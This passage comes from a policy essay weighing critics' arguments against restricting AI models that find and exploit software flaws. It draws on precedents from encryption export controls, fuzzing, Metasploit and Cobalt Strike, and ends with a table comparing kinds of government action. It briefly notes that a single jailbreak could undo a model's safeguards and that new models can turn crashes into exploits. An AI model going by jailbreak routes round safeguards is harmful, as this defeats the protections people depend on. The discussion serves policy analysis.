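Rules can also come late. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to reduce serious risks, but the powers to enforce this requirement were due to start only in August 2026, four months after Mythos Preview. Just Security, which wants more regulation, criticizes the Act for not defining how much reduction is enough.

Officials imposed the June restrictions within days, without publishing standards or giving Anthropic a chance to respond. Ball had already called the spring's informal controls a licensing regime with no basis in law, and worse than the Biden policies the administration had attacked. A slower process with written criteria would have served defenders better in this case, so the complaint that regulation is too slow is not a general argument against rules.

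Regulators can also learn by consulting practitioners. CISA worked with CERT/CC to develop the ranking method behind its deadlines, and open-source groups won the exemption for volunteers in the EU's Cyber Resilience Act.

Lewis suspects that some of the alarm about Mythos Preview came from "an intentional public relations campaign intended to support regulatory capture", in which an industry bends the rules to its own advantage. He offers no evidence for this. Anthropic does want a law that would let the government block unsafe models, and a large company can bear the cost of such a law more easily than a startup. But the first use of that kind of power took Anthropic's own flagship model off the market. Capture is a more serious danger with rules about AI models, where a handful of companies hold most of the expertise, than with patching deadlines for federal agencies.

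The Internet Governance Project extends the objection to voluntary schemes. Participation in Automated Indicator Sharing, CISA's older exchange for signs of attacks, had fallen by 65% from its 2020 peak, and by 2024 it had only 18 federal and 87 other participants. One private platform supplied 83% of the federal collection. The group expects the new clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, to give officials more control over AI. The figures are a good reason to think Gold Eagle may fail, but companies could ignore it if it proved useless, which they could not do with a rule.

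### Encryption and hacking tools

Saxe argues that governments have faced similar debates before. Officials feared strong encryption in the 1990s, and later people feared Metasploit, fuzzing and Kali Linux. Each time, he writes, those who said the technology would help defenders won the argument because they were right.

In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of strong encryption much as it restricted weapons. American companies gave foreign customers browsers with 40-bit keys, which have only about a trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher took eight days to break one of these keys. The government lifted most of the restrictions in 2000, but old software still supported the weak methods, and in 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using that weak encryption.

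Export controls on encryption made everyone less safe, but they are a less helpful guide to regulating models that write exploits. Officials feared that encryption would stop them from reading criminals' messages. But encryption protects its users immediately and cannot break into anything, whereas a model that finds flaws can directly harm third parties and protects people only after somebody has written and installed a patch.

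Fuzzing, or random testing, is a much closer match because it finds unknown flaws and anyone can use it. It grew out of a student project at the University of Wisconsin in 1988. Google's free fuzzing service for open-source projects, launched in 2016, had helped fix more than 13,000 vulnerabilities by 2025. Defenders clearly gained in the end, but it took almost thirty years and a rich sponsor. A fuzzer also only produces a crash, and an attacker still needed a skilled person to turn that crash into an exploit. The newest AI models can do this step themselves.

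Metasploit, a free toolkit from 2003, packages known exploits so that security testers can try them on their own systems. Kali Linux, released in 2013, is an operating system with hundreds of such tools preinstalled. Testers and criminals both rely on Metasploit and Kali, which made existing methods easier to use but did not discover new flaws.

Cobalt Strike, a similar product that Saxe doesn't mention, had a worse record. It simulates attacks, and its makers sell it only to customers they have vetted, but criminals use pirated copies. In 2023 Microsoft linked ransomware that relied on such copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. Fears about these tools therefore had some basis. But the vetting failed to keep the tool from criminals, which supports Saxe's doubts about restricting access.

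He leaves out the precedent that most helps his case. In 2013, 41 countries agreed to control exports of "intrusion software". The US government's first draft of its rule, in 2015, could have required a licence for ordinary defensive work, such as sending details of a flaw to a colleague abroad. Security companies protested, the government withdrew the draft, and in 2017 the countries added exemptions for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. The officials had not understood how defenders work, and practitioners were able to correct them before the rule took effect, which nobody had the chance to do in June 2026.

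### The danger of having no plan

Ball shares many of these worries but rejects the conclusion that markets will manage the risk. He writes that markets and lawsuits often deal badly with catastrophic tail risks (very unlikely events that would do enormous harm). One reason is that a company can't pay more than it owns. If one worth $10 billion might cause $100 billion of damage, the threat of a lawsuit makes it care about only a tenth of the harm. Ball also thinks that officials who deny such risks will panic when one becomes visible, and then regulate more harshly than they need to.

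Leicht and Phillips-Robins make the same argument about preparation. They expect that if civilian agencies have no tests or standards when a frightening model appears, the intelligence agencies and the military, which prefer secrecy and central control, will take over because nobody else can act. Officials would also regulate whatever they happened to hear about, and an AI company that discovered a danger in its own model might keep quiet to avoid a crackdown. Leicht and Phillips-Robins advise libertarians to help build expertise and limited policy options now, because demanding only deregulation will lose in an emergency.

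The events of June fit this account. The administration had resisted AI regulation and had only a new voluntary process in place when it turned to export controls. But one episode cannot show that better preparation would have produced a milder response, and a well-staffed regulator might find more reasons to intervene.

In his own proposal, Ball tries to prevent that by tying the limit to models that attackers can already get. Government testers would measure how well each new model finds flaws, and the minimum threshold would be the score of the best open-weight model in the world. They would test the new model without safeguards, with only those built into the model, and with every safeguard in place, then combine the three scores. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 40, and a new American model scores 70, 45 and 20. The new model's average is 45, so the developer would have to release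 it in stages. Once an open-weight model reached 46, the restriction would end. With a simple average, though, strong safeguards could lower a very dangerous model's score even though one successful jailbreak would undo them.

Ball doubts that CAISI could do all this work, and he fears that a regulator with sole control would keep models from the public. He therefore wants private organisations, licensed and supervised by the government, to check developers' safety claims. He is an affiliate of Fathom, a non-profit that has worked on legislation for such organisations.

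### What the critics would accept

Almost all of these critics want the government to do something. Stimson concedes that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos Preview. It wants more money and staff for patching, and criticises a proposal to cut $700 million from CISA's budget. Ball accepts staged release, a public-private consortium modelled on Glasswing, and funding for research on formal verification. Lewis doubts that anyone can patch fast enough and prefers police action against criminal networks and penalties for hostile governments. The Internet Governance Project supports voluntary disclosure between AI companies and software makers, without a federal clearinghouse.

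Saxe wants an institution that tracks how attackers and defenders actually use AI, and says donors are ready to fund it. He would support locking down a model if the evidence ever justified it. He also told ChinaTalk that "we probably need some kind of regulation" to make AI companies contain their own models where commercial pressure isn't enough. Regulating containment is different from limiting what defenders can buy. R Street makes the fewest concessions and calls for open, market-based access.

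None of the critics' essays argues against patching deadlines or duties on makers. An opponent of those rules has to rely on other objections, such as the danger of rushed patches or the burden of paperwork. The table applies the critics' five claims to each kind of government action.

| Claim | Limits on models | Patching mandates | Voluntary coordination | Public funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
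| Attackers already have enough ways in | Counts against them | Supports deadlines for known flaws, but deadlines do not stop stolen passwords | Supports ranking known dangers over collecting new flaws | Supports replacing old systems over searching for new flaws |
| Defenders gain more from AI | Counts against them where owners can patch | Counts weakly against them, since capable owners may act anyway | Little bearing | Supports help for owners who cannot patch |
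| Restriction concentrates power | Counts strongly against them | Counts weakly against them, since small makers find compliance harder | Counts against it only if officials choose who takes part | Counts weakly against it, since officials choose the recipients |
| Rules are slow, uninformed and open to capture | Counts strongly against them | Counts partly against them, less so where practitioners help write them | Counts weakly against it, since firms can leave | Counts weakly against it, since well-connected projects may get the money |
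| Earlier fears proved wrong | Counts partly against them | No bearing | No bearing | No bearing, though fuzzing shows the value of a sponsor |
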